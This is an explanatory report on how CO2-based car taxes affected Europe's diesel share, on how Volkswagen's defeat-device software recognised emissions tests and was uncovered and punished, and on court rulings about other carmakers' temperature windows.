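In April 2002 Britain began basing company car tax on CO2. An employee's taxable benefit became a percentage of the car's list price, and the percentage rose with the car's official CO2 figure. Diesels carried a small surcharge, but their lower CO2 figures could more than offset it.

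Britain's diesel share grew quickly in the following years. *Interactions between Climate and Local Air Pollution Policies* (Linn, 2016) covers nine countries, and the diesel share changed much between 2002 and 2010 in only three of them, Britain, Austria and Sweden. The company-car tax is a likely cause in Britain, since the country taxed petrol and diesel fuel equally, which gave its drivers less reason than others to choose diesel. But Britain had also started basing its annual car tax on CO2 a year earlier, and diesels were improving meanwhile, so national sales figures cannot show how much the company-car tax contributed.

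The new rules rewarded low CO2 figures, so any diesel growth they caused counts towards the effect of CO2 policy. Most estimates leave this growth out because they cover only taxes on buying and owning cars.

### Registration taxes in 15 countries

To measure the effect of car taxes across Europe, Gerlagh and colleagues compared 15 EU countries from 2001 to 2010. Tax rules varied so much that they needed a common way to describe them. They wrote the tax rate on a car as:

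τ = φ + θβ

Here τ is the tax as a share of the car's price, φ is the part that is the same for every car, β is the car's CO2 figure in g/km, and θ is the extra tax for each g/km. Suppose φ is 20% and θ is 0.1 percentage points. The tax is then 35% for a car emitting 150 g/km and 32% for one emitting 120 g/km. A government can raise θ to make the tax more sensitive to CO2, and can also lower φ to keep the average tax unchanged.

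They estimated both parts separately for petrol and diesel cars in each country and year, using a database of nearly 12,000 car prices and taxes. Their version of the formula used percentage differences in CO2. In 2001, registration tax was about 0.6 percentage points higher on a diesel that emitted 10% more CO2 than another, and by 2010 the difference was 1.4 points. For petrol cars, it grew only from 1.0 to 1.3 points.

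They then tested whether the diesel share and average CO2 changed more in countries whose taxes had changed more. They allowed for income, fuel taxes, permanent differences between countries and anything that affected all 15 countries in the same year, such as better engines.

Changes in registration taxes between 2001 and 2010 raised the diesel share by 6.5 percentage points and lowered the average CO2 figure of new cars by 1.3%. The switch to diesel accounted for 0.9 points of that 1.3%. This is roughly consistent with a simple estimate, since replacing 6.5% of cars with versions that emit 15% less CO2 saves about 1%. If every car emitted exactly its Euro 4 limit, a switch of that size would also raise average NOx by about 7%.

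In their summary, Gerlagh and colleagues attribute the whole 6.5 points to taxes becoming more sensitive to CO2, but their detailed results do not support this. The average registration tax also fell over the decade, from 46% to 40% of the pre-tax price for diesels and from 39% to 35% for petrol cars. Multiplying each change by its estimated effect gives a little over 4 points for the lower taxes and a little over 2 for the closer link with CO2. Lower taxes presumably helped diesels because diesels cost more before tax, so a percentage tax adds more to their price.

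The two changes partly overlap. The Netherlands, for example, cut its average tax partly by giving discounts to low-CO2 cars. CO2 policy therefore accounts for between 2 and 6.5 points.

Even that range may be too high for Europe as a whole, because the averages give every country the same weight. Germany, France, Italy and Britain, where most of the cars were sold, had low registration taxes that hardly depended on CO2. On the other hand, the method cannot detect the effect of EU-wide policies, which it treats as part of the common trend.

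### Taxing cars compared with taxing fuel

As in Durrmeyer's model of France, the effect of a CO2 tax on NOx depends on how many buyers switch from petrol to diesel. Linn's 2016 study puts this in two equations. If *s* is the diesel share, then:

average NOx = *s* × diesel NOx + (1 − *s*) × petrol NOx

change in average NOx = change in *s* × (diesel NOx − petrol NOx)

The second equation holds because Linn assumes that each type of car emits exactly its legal limit, so only a switch between fuels changes average NOx.

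Linn used registrations in nine countries between 2002 and 2010 to estimate how buyers respond. As in the 2014 study, the main comparison was between petrol and diesel versions of the same car, so that features such as better seats could not distort the result. Linn then simulated a tax of €20 for each g/km of CO2. At that rate, the tax on two cars 30 g/km apart would differ by €600, close to the €700 difference in the French example. A second simulation taxed the carbon in fuel instead, at a rate that cut average CO2 by the same amount.

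| | Without the tax | With the tax on cars | With the tax on fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel share | 50.5% | 54.1% | 50.9% |
| Change in average CO2 | – | −1.0% | −1.0% |
| Change in average NOx | – | +3.6% | +0.4% |

In percentage terms, the tax on cars raises NOx more than three times as much as it lowers CO2. The fuel tax does much less harm because, in Linn's estimates, buyers facing higher fuel costs mostly choose a more efficient car that uses the same fuel. The fuel tax also discourages driving, an effect the table leaves out.

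Linn's text differs slightly from these detailed figures, giving the CO2 cut as 1.3% rather than 1.0% and the fuel tax's effect on NOx as one-tenth of the car tax's rather than about 12%. The size of the fuel tax is less clear, because Linn describes it both as €14.40 per tonne of CO2 and as a 10% rise in fuel prices. A litre of petrol produces about 2.35 kg of CO2, so €14.40 per tonne would add only about 3 cents per litre.

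The responses vary widely between countries. In Germany the tax on cars raises the diesel share from 43% to 53% and NOx by 11%. In the Netherlands NOx rises by only about 1%.

Linn acknowledges that assuming diesels meet their limits understates the harm. The study's averages match the Euro 5 limits, which did not apply to all new cars until 2011. If diesels emitted four times their limit on the road and petrol cars met theirs, the same switch would raise average NOx by about 6%, and the increase in grams would be 5.5 times as large as if diesels met their limit.

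By a rough calculation, the average car in the simulation emits 0.33 tonnes less CO2 and 0.86 kg more NOx over 200,000 km. At €40 per tonne, the CO2 saving is worth about €13. The extra NOx costs about as much, €9 to €15, at the €10.10 to €17.60 per kilogram that the OECD cites for Ireland. If diesels emit four times their NOx limit, the extra NOx costs €48 to €83.

The published version, *Interactions between Climate and Local Air Pollution Policies* (Linn, 2019), added particulates and reached a similar result. The harm from particulates and NOx roughly offset the benefit of lower CO2, and taxing fuel still had an advantage.

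That advantage depends on the method. When Linn used national averages instead of data on individual car models, the fuel tax caused more switching to diesel than the car tax did. Linn prefers the detailed data because they account for differences between cars and predict sales better. Gerlagh and colleagues used national averages and also found that fuel taxes had a clear effect on the diesel share. But Linn's criticism only partly applies to them, because they accounted for permanent differences between countries and Linn's simpler model did not.

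### Low CO2 without diesels

The Netherlands and Denmark taxed diesel cars more heavily than petrol cars and still had low average CO2 figures in 2013, which shows that a country could tax CO2 without a diesel boom.

The Dutch combined cheap diesel fuel with a high registration tax on diesel cars. According to Gerlagh and colleagues, the aim was to have long-distance drivers buy diesels and everyone else buy petrol cars. In a 2014 study, Linn also identifies car taxes as an important reason for the low Dutch diesel share, which averaged 24% between 2002 and 2010.

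Between 2002 and 2010, new Dutch cars averaged 166 g/km of CO2, compared with 149 g/km in France, where 71% of new cars were diesels. The Dutch average fell after the government made its registration tax much more sensitive to CO2. By 2011, a car that was 10% more efficient cost about 3% less after tax.

The Dutch result for 2013 also needs some discounting. Plug-in hybrids, which had very low official CO2 figures and large tax breaks, helped lower the average, and Dutch company cars emitted far more CO2 on the road than in the test. Gerlagh and colleagues suggest that aggressive taxes may explain the fall in CO2 in Denmark, but they also cite a study in which better technology explains more of the fall than the 2007 tax reform does.

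Gerlagh and colleagues estimate that a tax making diesels about 10% more expensive relative to petrol cars lowers the diesel share by seven to nine percentage points but raises average CO2 emissions by about 2%. That increase is larger than the 1.3% reduction from all the changes in registration taxes between 2001 and 2010.

Governments could therefore have avoided the shift to diesel, but they would have needed stronger incentives for efficient petrol cars to save as much CO2. Durrmeyer's simulations for France suggest this was possible, since schemes that gave diesels no rebate achieved the same average CO2 emissions with less NOx.

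### How large a part CO2 policy played

The diesel share rose by 46 percentage points between the end of the 1980s and 2011. Changes in registration taxes account for at most about 6.5 points of that, or about a seventh of the rise, and the closer link between those taxes and CO2 for about a twentieth.

These figures leave out Britain's company-car tax and the carmakers' voluntary agreement, whose effects nobody has measured well. Even if these two policies added another 6.5 points, CO2 policy would account for less than a third of the rise. The EU's fleet targets probably added little, because the diesel share was no higher in 2011 than in 2007.

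CO2 taxes played a much larger part in Ireland and Norway, where they raised the diesel share by around 20 percentage points within a year or two, but these were small markets.

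## Volkswagen's defeat device

From 2008 to 2015 Volkswagen sold nearly 600,000 diesels in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test. The cars met the NOx limit in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the limit on the road. Volkswagen cheated so that it could sell diesels under America's strict NOx rules without the cost and inconvenience of controlling NOx properly. CO2 policy probably increased the number of such cars in Europe, but there is little sign that it caused the cheating.

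### A diesel for the American market

The fullest official account of the fraud is the statement of facts in the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* (2017). Volkswagen accepted the statement as true when it pleaded guilty to three crimes. The statement was negotiated and deals only with American law. The managers it describes, identified only by letters, all ranked below the company's management board.

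In 2006 Volkswagen engineers were designing a new two-litre diesel, the EA 189, for a project called US'07. Selling diesels in America was an important goal for the company. But from the 2007 model year, a manufacturer's cars sold there could average only about 43 mg/km of NOx, while Europe still allowed a diesel 250 mg/km. The managers in charge realised they could not design a diesel that met the American limit and also attracted enough customers.

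Each way of controlling NOx had a drawback that customers would notice. The 2009 Jetta had a NOx trap, which uses extra fuel and produces soot each time the engine clears it. Recirculating more exhaust gas also produces soot, which collects in the particle filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, the filter would have lasted only about 50,000 miles in normal use, not the 120,000 the rules required.

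Urea injection avoids most of these problems but uses up fluid. Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, designed a three-litre engine for larger cars and programmed it to inject less urea on the road than in the test. Injecting enough would have required more frequent refills or a bigger tank, taking up boot space. Thiruvengadam, a member of the West Virginia University team that later tested the cars, adds in *WVU Emissions Research and the VW Saga* that Volkswagen wanted to keep the price below $35,000 and avoid warranty claims.

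The limit could be met, since a BMW diesel with urea injection largely met it on the road. In *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, a briefing for the US Congress, Yacobucci (2015) concluded that technical feasibility did not appear to explain Volkswagen's decision. But the BMW was a large three-litre car, so it does not prove that Volkswagen could have met the limit in a car as small and inexpensive as the Jetta.

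Volkswagen's engineers borrowed the idea for the software from Audi. In May 2006 one of them warned colleagues by email that the Audi function existed purely to beat the test and could not be used in the American project in that form. That autumn other engineers took their objections to the head of engine development, who told them at a meeting in November to go ahead and, in effect, not to get caught. The project ran into technical problems in 2007, and a new head of the department approved it again after a heated meeting that October.

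### How the software recognised a test

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) worked out how the software operated by analysing the code of the engine control unit, the computer that manages fuel injection and exhaust treatment. Bosch, the German parts supplier, built the unit and wrote its code, and Volkswagen set the values that determined how the code behaved in each model. The researchers took most of the code from Volkswagen's website for repair shops. They also used Bosch's technical documents, which car enthusiasts had traded online. They could not confirm that these documents were authentic, but the key parts matched the code.

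The software set the car's mode with a variable called the "acoustic condition", where 1 meant test mode and 0 meant road mode. In one version for the Passat, the software set the value to 1 when the engine started, provided that the coolant, fuel and oil were between −50 °C and 140 °C and the air pressure was at least 795 hPa, roughly the pressure at an altitude of 2,000 metres. Almost any start meets these conditions, so nearly every journey began in test mode.

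The software then checked for signs that the car was not being tested. From 2007 the most important sign was the distance the car had covered. Official tests follow a published schedule of speeds, so anyone can calculate how far a car will have travelled at any point in the test. In the European test, the NEDC, a car covers about 4 km in the first 13 minutes. A driver who soon joins a motorway might cover 15 km in that time, and one stuck in traffic only 2 km.

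For each test it was meant to recognise, the software stored upper and lower limits for the distance travelled at every moment. Once the distance fell outside those limits, the software ruled out that test for the rest of the journey. When it had ruled out every stored test, it switched to road mode. It could also switch after a set time or number of engine revolutions.

The number of stored profiles grew from none in 2006 to five in 2007, seven in 2009 and eventually ten. One closely matched the main American city test, and another matched the American highway test. In firmware for European models, Contag and colleagues mostly found matches with the NEDC or its parts. A Passat version from December 2014 also matched the test that replaced the NEDC in 2017. This match may have been accidental, because one of that version's profiles was loose enough to fit ten different tests.

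Starting in test mode was safer for a company trying to hide the software. A car that wrongly stayed in test mode on the road would only run cleaner than Volkswagen intended, but one that wrongly switched to road mode in the laboratory would fail the emissions test.

In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars. The cars started in test mode, and engineers suspected that they were staying in it too long, which put extra stress on the exhaust system. The engineers explained this to two senior managers, who each told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate the software. To reduce the stress, the engineers changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it recognised a test.

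Volkswagen also used the steering wheel to recognize tests more reliably, because nobody turns it during a test on rollers. In the version that Contag and colleagues reconstructed, the software ruled out some of the stored tests if the wheel was turned more than 20 degrees from straight ahead for about a second. A manager approved the steering check in April 2013. Volkswagen put the check in new cars and later added it to existing ones during maintenance, telling regulators and customers that the update would improve the cars.

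### What changed in road mode

Contag and colleagues found that the acoustic condition could change the amounts of fuel injected and exhaust gas recirculated. Less recirculation means more NOx but less soot, so the particle filter lasts longer. They wrote a program to search for the time and distance checks in other versions of the code. Of the 924 versions it analysed, 406 contained a potential defeat device, and 333 of those had at least one active test profile. In 247 versions, the researchers confirmed that the acoustic condition affected the settings for exhaust gas recirculation.

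These figures count versions of the code, not cars. The researchers did not measure exhaust, so their work shows what the software could change but not how much extra NOx each change produced. They found strong evidence that Bosch created the function and Volkswagen activated it.

DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* (2015) reports that all three generations of Volkswagen's two-litre cars had a second set of engine settings intended only for certification tests. Some of these cars had NOx traps and others had urea injection, so their owners had paid for expensive equipment that the software kept from working properly.

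### Three cars in California

The ICCT commissioned a study of diesels sold in America because it hoped to show European lawmakers that low NOx emissions were achievable, according to Thiruvengadam. It knew that European diesels emitted far more NOx on the road than in the test, but it was not trying to catch Volkswagen. It expected the American versions to be cleaner because the American limit was stricter.

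West Virginia University won the contract, worth about $69,000, and tested three cars between March and May 2013. The team put measuring equipment on board and drove the cars along five routes: a motorway and city streets in Los Angeles, hills outside the city, and the centres of San Diego and San Francisco. It also tested the two Volkswagens on rollers. The road results below come from the team's report of May 2014.

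| Car | NOx control | Laboratory result | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | NOx trap | within the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | urea injection | within the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | urea injection | – | at or below the limit, except on the hilly route |

At 35 times a limit of 43 mg/km, the Jetta emitted about 1,500 mg/km, three times what Europe had allowed new diesels in 2001.

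The team checked the cars for faults and found none, but it did not find the defeat device either. High emissions on the road could have come from a poor design, and Thiruvengadam stresses that nobody could identify a defeat device from three cars. The study gave regulators a reason to ask questions. The BMW's results also made it harder to blame Volkswagen's on diesel engines or the measuring equipment.

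### From the study to the admission

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. Oliver Schmidt, who ran the company's American environmental compliance office, wrote to a colleague: "It should first be decided whether we are honest." Managers chose to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. In April, employees gave one of these managers a presentation that included the possible fines per car.

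The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator, took up the investigation with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In October 2014 Volkswagen employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems for the high readings. In December the company announced a voluntary recall to update the cars' software. CARB then tested updated cars and found that the recall had only a limited effect, according to the EPA's later notice of violation. CARB widened its tests and asked increasingly specific questions, and none of Volkswagen's explanations fitted the results.

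Volkswagen could not sell its 2016 diesels without new certificates, and the regulators threatened to withhold them until it explained the emissions. On 18 August 2015 managers approved a script that again concealed the software, for a meeting with CARB the next day. At the meeting, an employee ignored the instructions and revealed that some cars treated their exhaust differently on rollers and on the road. On 3 September a senior manager formally admitted that Volkswagen had installed a defeat device.

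The EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September. The accompanying announcement, the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* (2015), covered about 482,000 cars with four-cylinder engines. On 2 November the EPA also accused the company over its three-litre cars, which emitted up to nine times the limit. Volkswagen denied the accusation the same day, but on 19 November Audi representatives admitted that these cars had a defeat device too.

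Shortly before the September admission, Volkswagen's lawyers in America prepared an order to preserve documents. Some employees in Germany destroyed files before it reached them, which led to the charge of obstructing justice. Volkswagen later reported the destruction to prosecutors and recovered many of the files.

### Why official tests had missed it

The fixed, published schedule that makes test results comparable also told Volkswagen exactly what its software had to recognise.

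In the United States, manufacturers had to test used cars, and the EPA tested a few dozen more each year in its own laboratory. According to Yacobucci, neither programme revealed a problem with the Volkswagens, and only non-standard testing exposed it. More standard tests would not have helped, because every car with the software would have passed.

American law also required carmakers to disclose any software or device that could turn emission controls up or down. They had to list each one, explain why the car needed it and name the conditions it sensed, according to the ICCT (2016). Volkswagen omitted the defeat device from its applications. Without that disclosure, regulators would have had to find the function in the car's software, which can run to 100 million lines of code in a premium car.

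Contag and colleagues wrote a program that took less than two minutes on average to search the engine software for Volkswagen's method. But they designed it after they knew what to look for, and it would miss a defeat device that used only a timer or the outside temperature. Their results make a good case for inspecting software as well as exhaust, but inspectors would still need some idea of how a company might cheat.

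European checks were weaker. The rules applied to a car when it was produced, and Yacobucci notes that they did not include American-style surveillance testing. Europe relied more on government testing before sale, which had not caught Volkswagen either.

### What it cost Volkswagen

Roughly 11 million cars had the software. Only about one in twenty of them was in the United States, but most of the early penalties and compensation were paid there. The figures below come mainly from Thiruvengadam's summary.

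| American settlement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Buying back or repairing two-litre cars and compensating their owners | up to $10.0 bn |
| Fund to reduce NOx from other sources, two-litre cars | $2.7 bn |
| Investment in zero-emission vehicles | $2.0 bn |
| Buying back or repairing three-litre cars | $1.0 bn |
| Other payments for three-litre cars | $0.25 bn |
| Volkswagen dealers | $1.2 bn |
| Criminal fine | $2.8 bn |
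| Civil penalties | $1.5 bn |

These add up to about $21 billion, or $36,000 for each of the roughly 590,000 cars counted in the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. That is more than the $35,000 price Volkswagen had wanted to stay below.

Volkswagen's criminal fine of $2.8 billion could have been much larger. Prosecutors put the loss from the offence at about $8.5 billion, after halving it to allow for the risk of losing in court. The sentencing guidelines set the fine at two to four times this amount, or $17 billion to $34 billion. Volkswagen received a discount of about 20% from the bottom of the range for cooperating, which left $13.7 billion. It then received credit for $11 billion in payments to owners and the NOx fund, bringing the figure to $2.7 billion, close to the final fine.

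In June 2018 German prosecutors fined the company another €1 billion. By that September the expected total cost had passed €30 billion, and press reports in 2025 put it at about €33 billion. Much of this is for buybacks, repairs and compensation rather than penalties. The total excludes the harm to people who breathed the extra NOx.

### The criminal cases

In January 2017 American prosecutors announced charges against six Volkswagen executives and employees, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Schmidt was arrested in the United States, pleaded guilty and received seven years in prison. James Liang, an engineer who had helped develop the software, had already pleaded guilty and received 40 months. Most of the others accused were in Germany, which does not normally extradite its citizens to the United States. In 2018 prosecutors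 also charged Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive until the scandal broke. The US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Diesel Engine Vehicle Matters* still lists his case as pending.

In Germany, a Munich court gave Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, a suspended sentence in 2023 after he confessed. The largest group of cases is in Braunschweig, near Volkswagen's headquarters. In 2025 the court there convicted four former managers of fraud after a trial lasting almost four years. It sentenced two to several years in prison and gave the other two suspended sentences, but the verdict is under appeal. Winterkorn, who denies wrongdoing, went on trial there in September 2024, but the court soon halted the proceedings after he was injured in an accident at home.

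The fourth large fraud trial did not open as planned on 2 November 2026, according to inFranken.de's *Prozess zum VW-Dieselskandal verzögert* (2026). The fifth and last began on 24 November, with six former managers and employees as defendants. Prosecutors accuse them, among other things, of failing to stop the production and sale of cars they knew had an illegal device. The court has scheduled more than 150 hearings until December 2028, and four trials are now under way, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Abgasaffäre* (2026). More than eleven years after the admission, German courts have still not finally settled who was responsible.

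Separate European court cases dealt with what counts as a defeat device and with other carmakers' diesels.

### Whether CO2 policy led to the cheating

The case against CO2 policy is that governments rewarded low CO2 figures, so carmakers came to depend on diesels. Controlling a diesel's NOx uses fuel and therefore raises its CO2. On this argument, Volkswagen turned the controls down to keep CO2 low, and would have had no reason to do so without the reward.

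CO2 policy helped carmakers sell diesels, but most of diesel's growth in Europe had other causes. When a Volkswagen manager approved the defeat device in November 2006, the EU had not announced binding CO2 targets, and the Norwegian, French and Irish tax reforms had not begun. The carmakers' voluntary agreement of 1998 and Britain's CO2-based taxes were already in force, so CO2 policy could have influenced the company's plans, but much less than it would have a few years later.

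Cutting NOx can also raise CO2 emissions, but only slightly. Clearing a NOx trap raises fuel use by around 2%, while urea injection lets engineers tune the engine for efficiency. If Volkswagen's main concern had been fuel use, a working urea system would have solved most of its problem. Yet the Passat had urea injection and still emitted 5 to 20 times the NOx limit. The reasons in the statement of facts are mostly about appealing to customers, including concerns about boot space and urea refills.

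Volkswagen used the device to cheat the NOx test, and it did little to lower the official CO2 figure. European laboratories measured CO2 and NOx in the same test, when the software had the NOx controls fully on, so any fuel those controls used counted towards the CO2 figure. Turning the controls down on the road saved the driver fuel, but it did not lower the car's CO2 tax or help Volkswagen meet its fleet target.

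The fleet CO2 targets indirectly gave Volkswagen a reason to keep cheating in Europe after 2012, even if it had started for other reasons. Meeting the NOx limit without cheating would have made diesels more expensive or less convenient, so the company would probably have sold fewer of them. Its average CO2 figure would then have risen, which became costly once the targets applied.

The American cars are the strongest evidence that CO2 policy was not necessary for Volkswagen to cheat. The United States had no CO2-based registration tax, and diesels were a tiny part of its market. It did reward fuel economy through fleet standards, and buyers of the 2009 Jetta diesel could claim a $1,300 federal tax credit. These incentives may have made diesels more appealing, but Volkswagen's immediate reason for using the software was to get around America's strict NOx limit.

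Carmakers had also cheated long before governments taxed CO2. Yacobucci lists American defeat-device cases against Volkswagen and Chrysler in 1973, and against seven makers of heavy-duty engines in 1998. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs whose engines ran on a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, according to Contag and colleagues. This cured a stalling problem but raised carbon monoxide emissions above the limit, and regulators missed it because they tested cars with the air conditioning off. Emission controls often make a car worse in ways its owner notices, and that was enough to tempt companies to cheat even without any reward for low CO2.

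On 3 November 2015 Volkswagen announced a separate problem. An internal investigation had found irregularities in the official CO2 figures of about 800,000 cars, including some with petrol engines, and the company put the possible cost at €2 billion. Many countries based car taxes on these figures, so Volkswagen offered to pay any extra tax that owners owed.

The problem turned out to be much smaller. On 9 December Volkswagen said that further checks had found deviations in only nine model variants, with combined annual production of about 36,000 cars. The figures were wrong by a few grams per kilometre on average, and the company no longer expected the €2 billion cost. This episode concerned the official CO2 figures, which CO2 policy rewarded carmakers for lowering, but it was unrelated to the NOx software. It also reveals little about the legal test flexibilities that accounted for much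 of the gap between official and on-road CO2 at every carmaker.

CO2 policy contributed to the scandal most clearly by putting more of the affected cars on the road. Registration taxes, plus a generous allowance for company-car taxes and the voluntary agreement, accounted for at most about 13 percentage points of diesel's 56% share of new European cars in 2011. If Volkswagen's customers responded like other buyers, these policies led to at most about a quarter of the company's European diesel sales that year, and the rest of the cars would have been sold anyway with the same software.

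## Other carmakers' emission controls in court

Government tests in Germany, Britain and France in 2015 and 2016 found that many other manufacturers' diesels also emitted much more NOx on the road than in the laboratory, although the British testers found no other software similar to Volkswagen's. Many of these cars turned their NOx controls down in cold or hot weather, which the EU Court of Justice considers illegal in most cases. In July 2026 the High Court in London interpreted the same law much more narrowly and rejected most claims against five carmakers.

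### The national tests of 2015 and 2016

The judgment in the London case summarises all three test programmes (Cockerill, 2026, *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*). Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, tested diesels in late 2015 and published the results the following spring. It used altered versions of the NEDC. One change was to start with a warm engine, which should, if anything, have made the test easier. Cars from all five of the carmakers later on trial in London still exceeded their NOx limits.

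In April 2016 the British Department for Transport reported that it had looked for software that recognised the official test and found it only in Volkswagen's cars. But many other cars exceeded the limits by a wide margin on the road. The department found that carmakers were varying exhaust gas recirculation, the cheapest NOx control, according to the temperature, in both older Euro 5 cars and the newest Euro 6 models.

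A French commission published its own results that July. In France and Germany, the carmakers' most common explanation was that they had to protect engine components. In Britain, they said they were preventing soot deposits at low temperatures.

Both sides in the London case agreed that the Euro 5 and Euro 6 limits applied only in the official test, so high NOx on the road did not make a car illegal. The legal question was whether the software that reduced the NOx controls counted as a defeat device.

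### How a temperature window works

The engine's computer controls how far the exhaust gas recirculation valve opens, based on factors such as engine speed, load and temperature. Recirculation works fully only within a range of outside temperatures, called the temperature window. Outside that range, the software partly or completely closes the valve, and NOx emissions rise.

The NEDC took place at 20–30 °C, so a car whose window covered that range had its lowest emissions in the laboratory. Suppose a car emits 180 mg/km inside its window and 600 mg/km outside it. If it does half of its driving outside the window, it averages 390 mg/km on the road, but its official figure is 180 mg/km.

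Carmakers had engineering reasons to reduce recirculation in the cold. Unburnt fuel in the exhaust condenses on cool surfaces and can bind soot into a sticky layer that clogs the cooler or jams the valve. A valve stuck open can make the engine jerk or stall. Mercedes also argued that cold air makes combustion less stable, and that this effect can begin at 5 °C. Ford and Peugeot-Citroën warned of engine fires, among other dangers.

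Renault had the most detailed evidence. Between August 2003 and August 2007 it recorded about 6,000 incidents a month involving recirculation systems in its Euro 3 and Euro 4 cars, though not all were dangerous. In 2007 a diesel carrying a journalist at the Tour de France lost power and caught fire because of a clogged particle filter. Cockerill thought this was a poor example, since Renault had fixed the fault with a new air duct, but she accepted that the wider problems had caused the company grave concern.

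Critics reply that the temperature windows suit the laboratory much better than the European climate. London's average annual temperature is about 11 °C, so a car whose NOx controls need 15 °C to work fully will often run there without their full effect.

The car owners in the London case also pointed to updates that all five companies on trial released after the Volkswagen scandal. These widened the conditions in which some of their cars used high rates of recirculation. The companies did not change the adjustments in their official emission figures for wear and for how often the particle filter has to burn off its soot. The owners took this as a sign that extra recirculation did little harm.

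This is good evidence that the original windows were narrower than necessary, but it does not prove that the cars could have used full recirculation in all weather. Changing the adjustments would have required amending the car's type approval. The owners themselves alleged that Mercedes had told its engineers to increase recirculation only as far as the existing figures allowed.

They also alleged that Mercedes used less recirculation in Europe than in similar American models to improve fuel economy and performance, partly, they said, because European taxes and buyers penalised high CO2 emissions. But, as with Volkswagen's software, reducing recirculation only on the road saved the driver fuel without lowering the official CO2 figure.

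### The legal definition and its exceptions

Article 3(10) of the EU's 2007 emissions regulation defines a defeat device as any element of a car's design that senses temperature, speed or any other parameter "for the purpose of activating, modulating, delaying or deactivating" part of the emission controls, and that reduces their effectiveness in conditions drivers can reasonably expect in "normal vehicle operation and use".

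Article 5(2) bans these devices but allows three exceptions:

- The car needs the device to protect the engine against damage or accident, and for safe operation.
- The device operates only as far as is necessary to start the engine.
- The emissions test substantially includes the conditions in which the device operates.

A temperature window senses temperature and adjusts an emission control, so it seems to fit the first part of the definition. But the wording leaves it arguable whether the device must also be intended to make the car do better in the test. Carmakers also relied heavily on the engine protection exception.

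In January 2017 the European Commission advised national authorities to interpret that exception narrowly. It said they should ask for proof of catastrophic engine damage and reject long-term durability as a reason for reducing emission controls. The guidance came after the cars in the London case had been designed, but the owners cited it to support their reading of the original law.

### The EU Court of Justice

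The Court of Justice first ruled on the definition of a defeat device in December 2020, in case C-693/18, which concerned software that recognised the emissions test. It held that such software was a defeat device, even if the NOx controls occasionally worked just as well on the road. Engine protection could justify a device only if it prevented sudden damage that created a specific danger while driving, so preventing gradual clogging and ageing was not enough.

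In July 2022 the Court decided three Austrian cases (C-128/20, C-134/20 and C-145/20) about Volkswagen diesels in which a software update had left exhaust gas recirculation fully effective only between 15 and 33 °C. The Court held that this temperature window was a defeat device because temperatures below 15 °C are normal in the EU.

The Court further limited the engine protection exception. A carmaker could not rely on it if another technical solution had been available when the car was approved. Nor could it do so if the device would have to operate for most of the year, because the exception would then apply more often than the ban. In C-145/20 the Court added that a car with an illegal defeat device lacks the quality a buyer can reasonably expect.

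In March 2023, in case C-100/21, which concerned a Mercedes, the Court ruled that buyers of cars with an illegal device could claim compensation from the manufacturer. Such a device can lead an authority to withdraw a car's approval, which leaves its owner uncertain whether they can keep using it. The Court therefore held that the emission rules protect individual buyers as well as the public, but it left the details of compensation largely to national law.

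### The London judgment

The London case brings together claims by around 1.6 million owners of Euro 5 and Euro 6 diesels. The trial began in October 2025 and examined 20 sample vehicles made by Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. Engineers restored the cars to their earlier software and tested them in the laboratory and on the road. The owners alleged about 40 defeat devices, including temperature windows and software that limited urea injection. They said only about seven of these detected that a car was being tested, and did not allege that any was the same as Volkswagen's.

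The owners argued that the NOx controls should work almost exactly as they did in the test at any temperature from −15 to 40 °C, unless a narrow exception applied. By this reading, even a tiny, momentary reduction in exhaust recirculation at −10 °C would involve a defeat device. Cockerill thought this would make nearly every Euro 5 and Euro 6 diesel illegal. Some carmakers argued that the law banned only true cheating devices. Others said they could accept higher NOx in exchange for lower CO2, but Cockerill thought this would give them almost unlimited freedom over emissions once a car had passed the test.

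On 10 July 2026 Cockerill ruled that a defeat device must sense one or more conditions of the test and have the purpose of making the emission controls work better in the test than outside it. Reducing the controls in ordinary driving was not enough to meet this definition, so most of the alleged devices, including the temperature windows, fell outside it.

England could take a different view from the EU because of Brexit. The 2020 ruling came shortly before the transition period ended, but English courts do not have to follow EU rulings made after that date. According to the claimants' solicitors, Leigh Day (2026), Cockerill chose not to follow several of the EU Court's main decisions. But she agreed that buyers could sue the manufacturer.

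| Question | EU Court of Justice | High Court in London |
|---|---|---|
| Must the device be meant to do better in the test? | No | Yes |
| What kind of engine damage can justify a device? | Sudden damage that creates a danger while driving | The same |
| Can the engine protection exception cover a device that operates for most of the year? | No | Yes |
| Does an available alternative technology rule out that exception? | Yes | Not necessarily |
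| Does an illegal device automatically mean the car is of unsatisfactory quality? | Yes | No |
| Can buyers sue the manufacturer? | Yes | Yes |

Cockerill's definition fits the fact that the emission limits applied only in the test. If every reduction in emission controls outside the test were illegal, carmakers would almost have to match their laboratory results on the road, which the law did not require. But under her definition, the engine protection exception would have little use, because a device meant to improve test results would rarely be necessary to protect an engine. It is hard to see why lawmakers would have included the exception if they had wanted to ban only such devices.

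Under the EU Court's approach, a carmaker may use the exception to reduce the controls when there is a real and immediate danger, but must otherwise keep them working in normal conditions. Normal conditions are hard to define. Cockerill considered the question in case a higher court rejected her definition, and settled on temperatures from 3 to 30 °C, altitudes up to about 600 metres, and no more than 95% of the engine's speed and torque range. Even within those limits, a temperature window that began at 15 °C would exclude a lot of normal driving.

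### Recognising a test and designing for its conditions

Volkswagen's software recognised the test itself, so two trips at the same temperature and with the same demands on the engine could produce very different amounts of NOx. An English judge ruled in 2020 that the software was a defeat device and rejected Volkswagen's argument that lower emissions of other pollutants could make up for the extra NOx.

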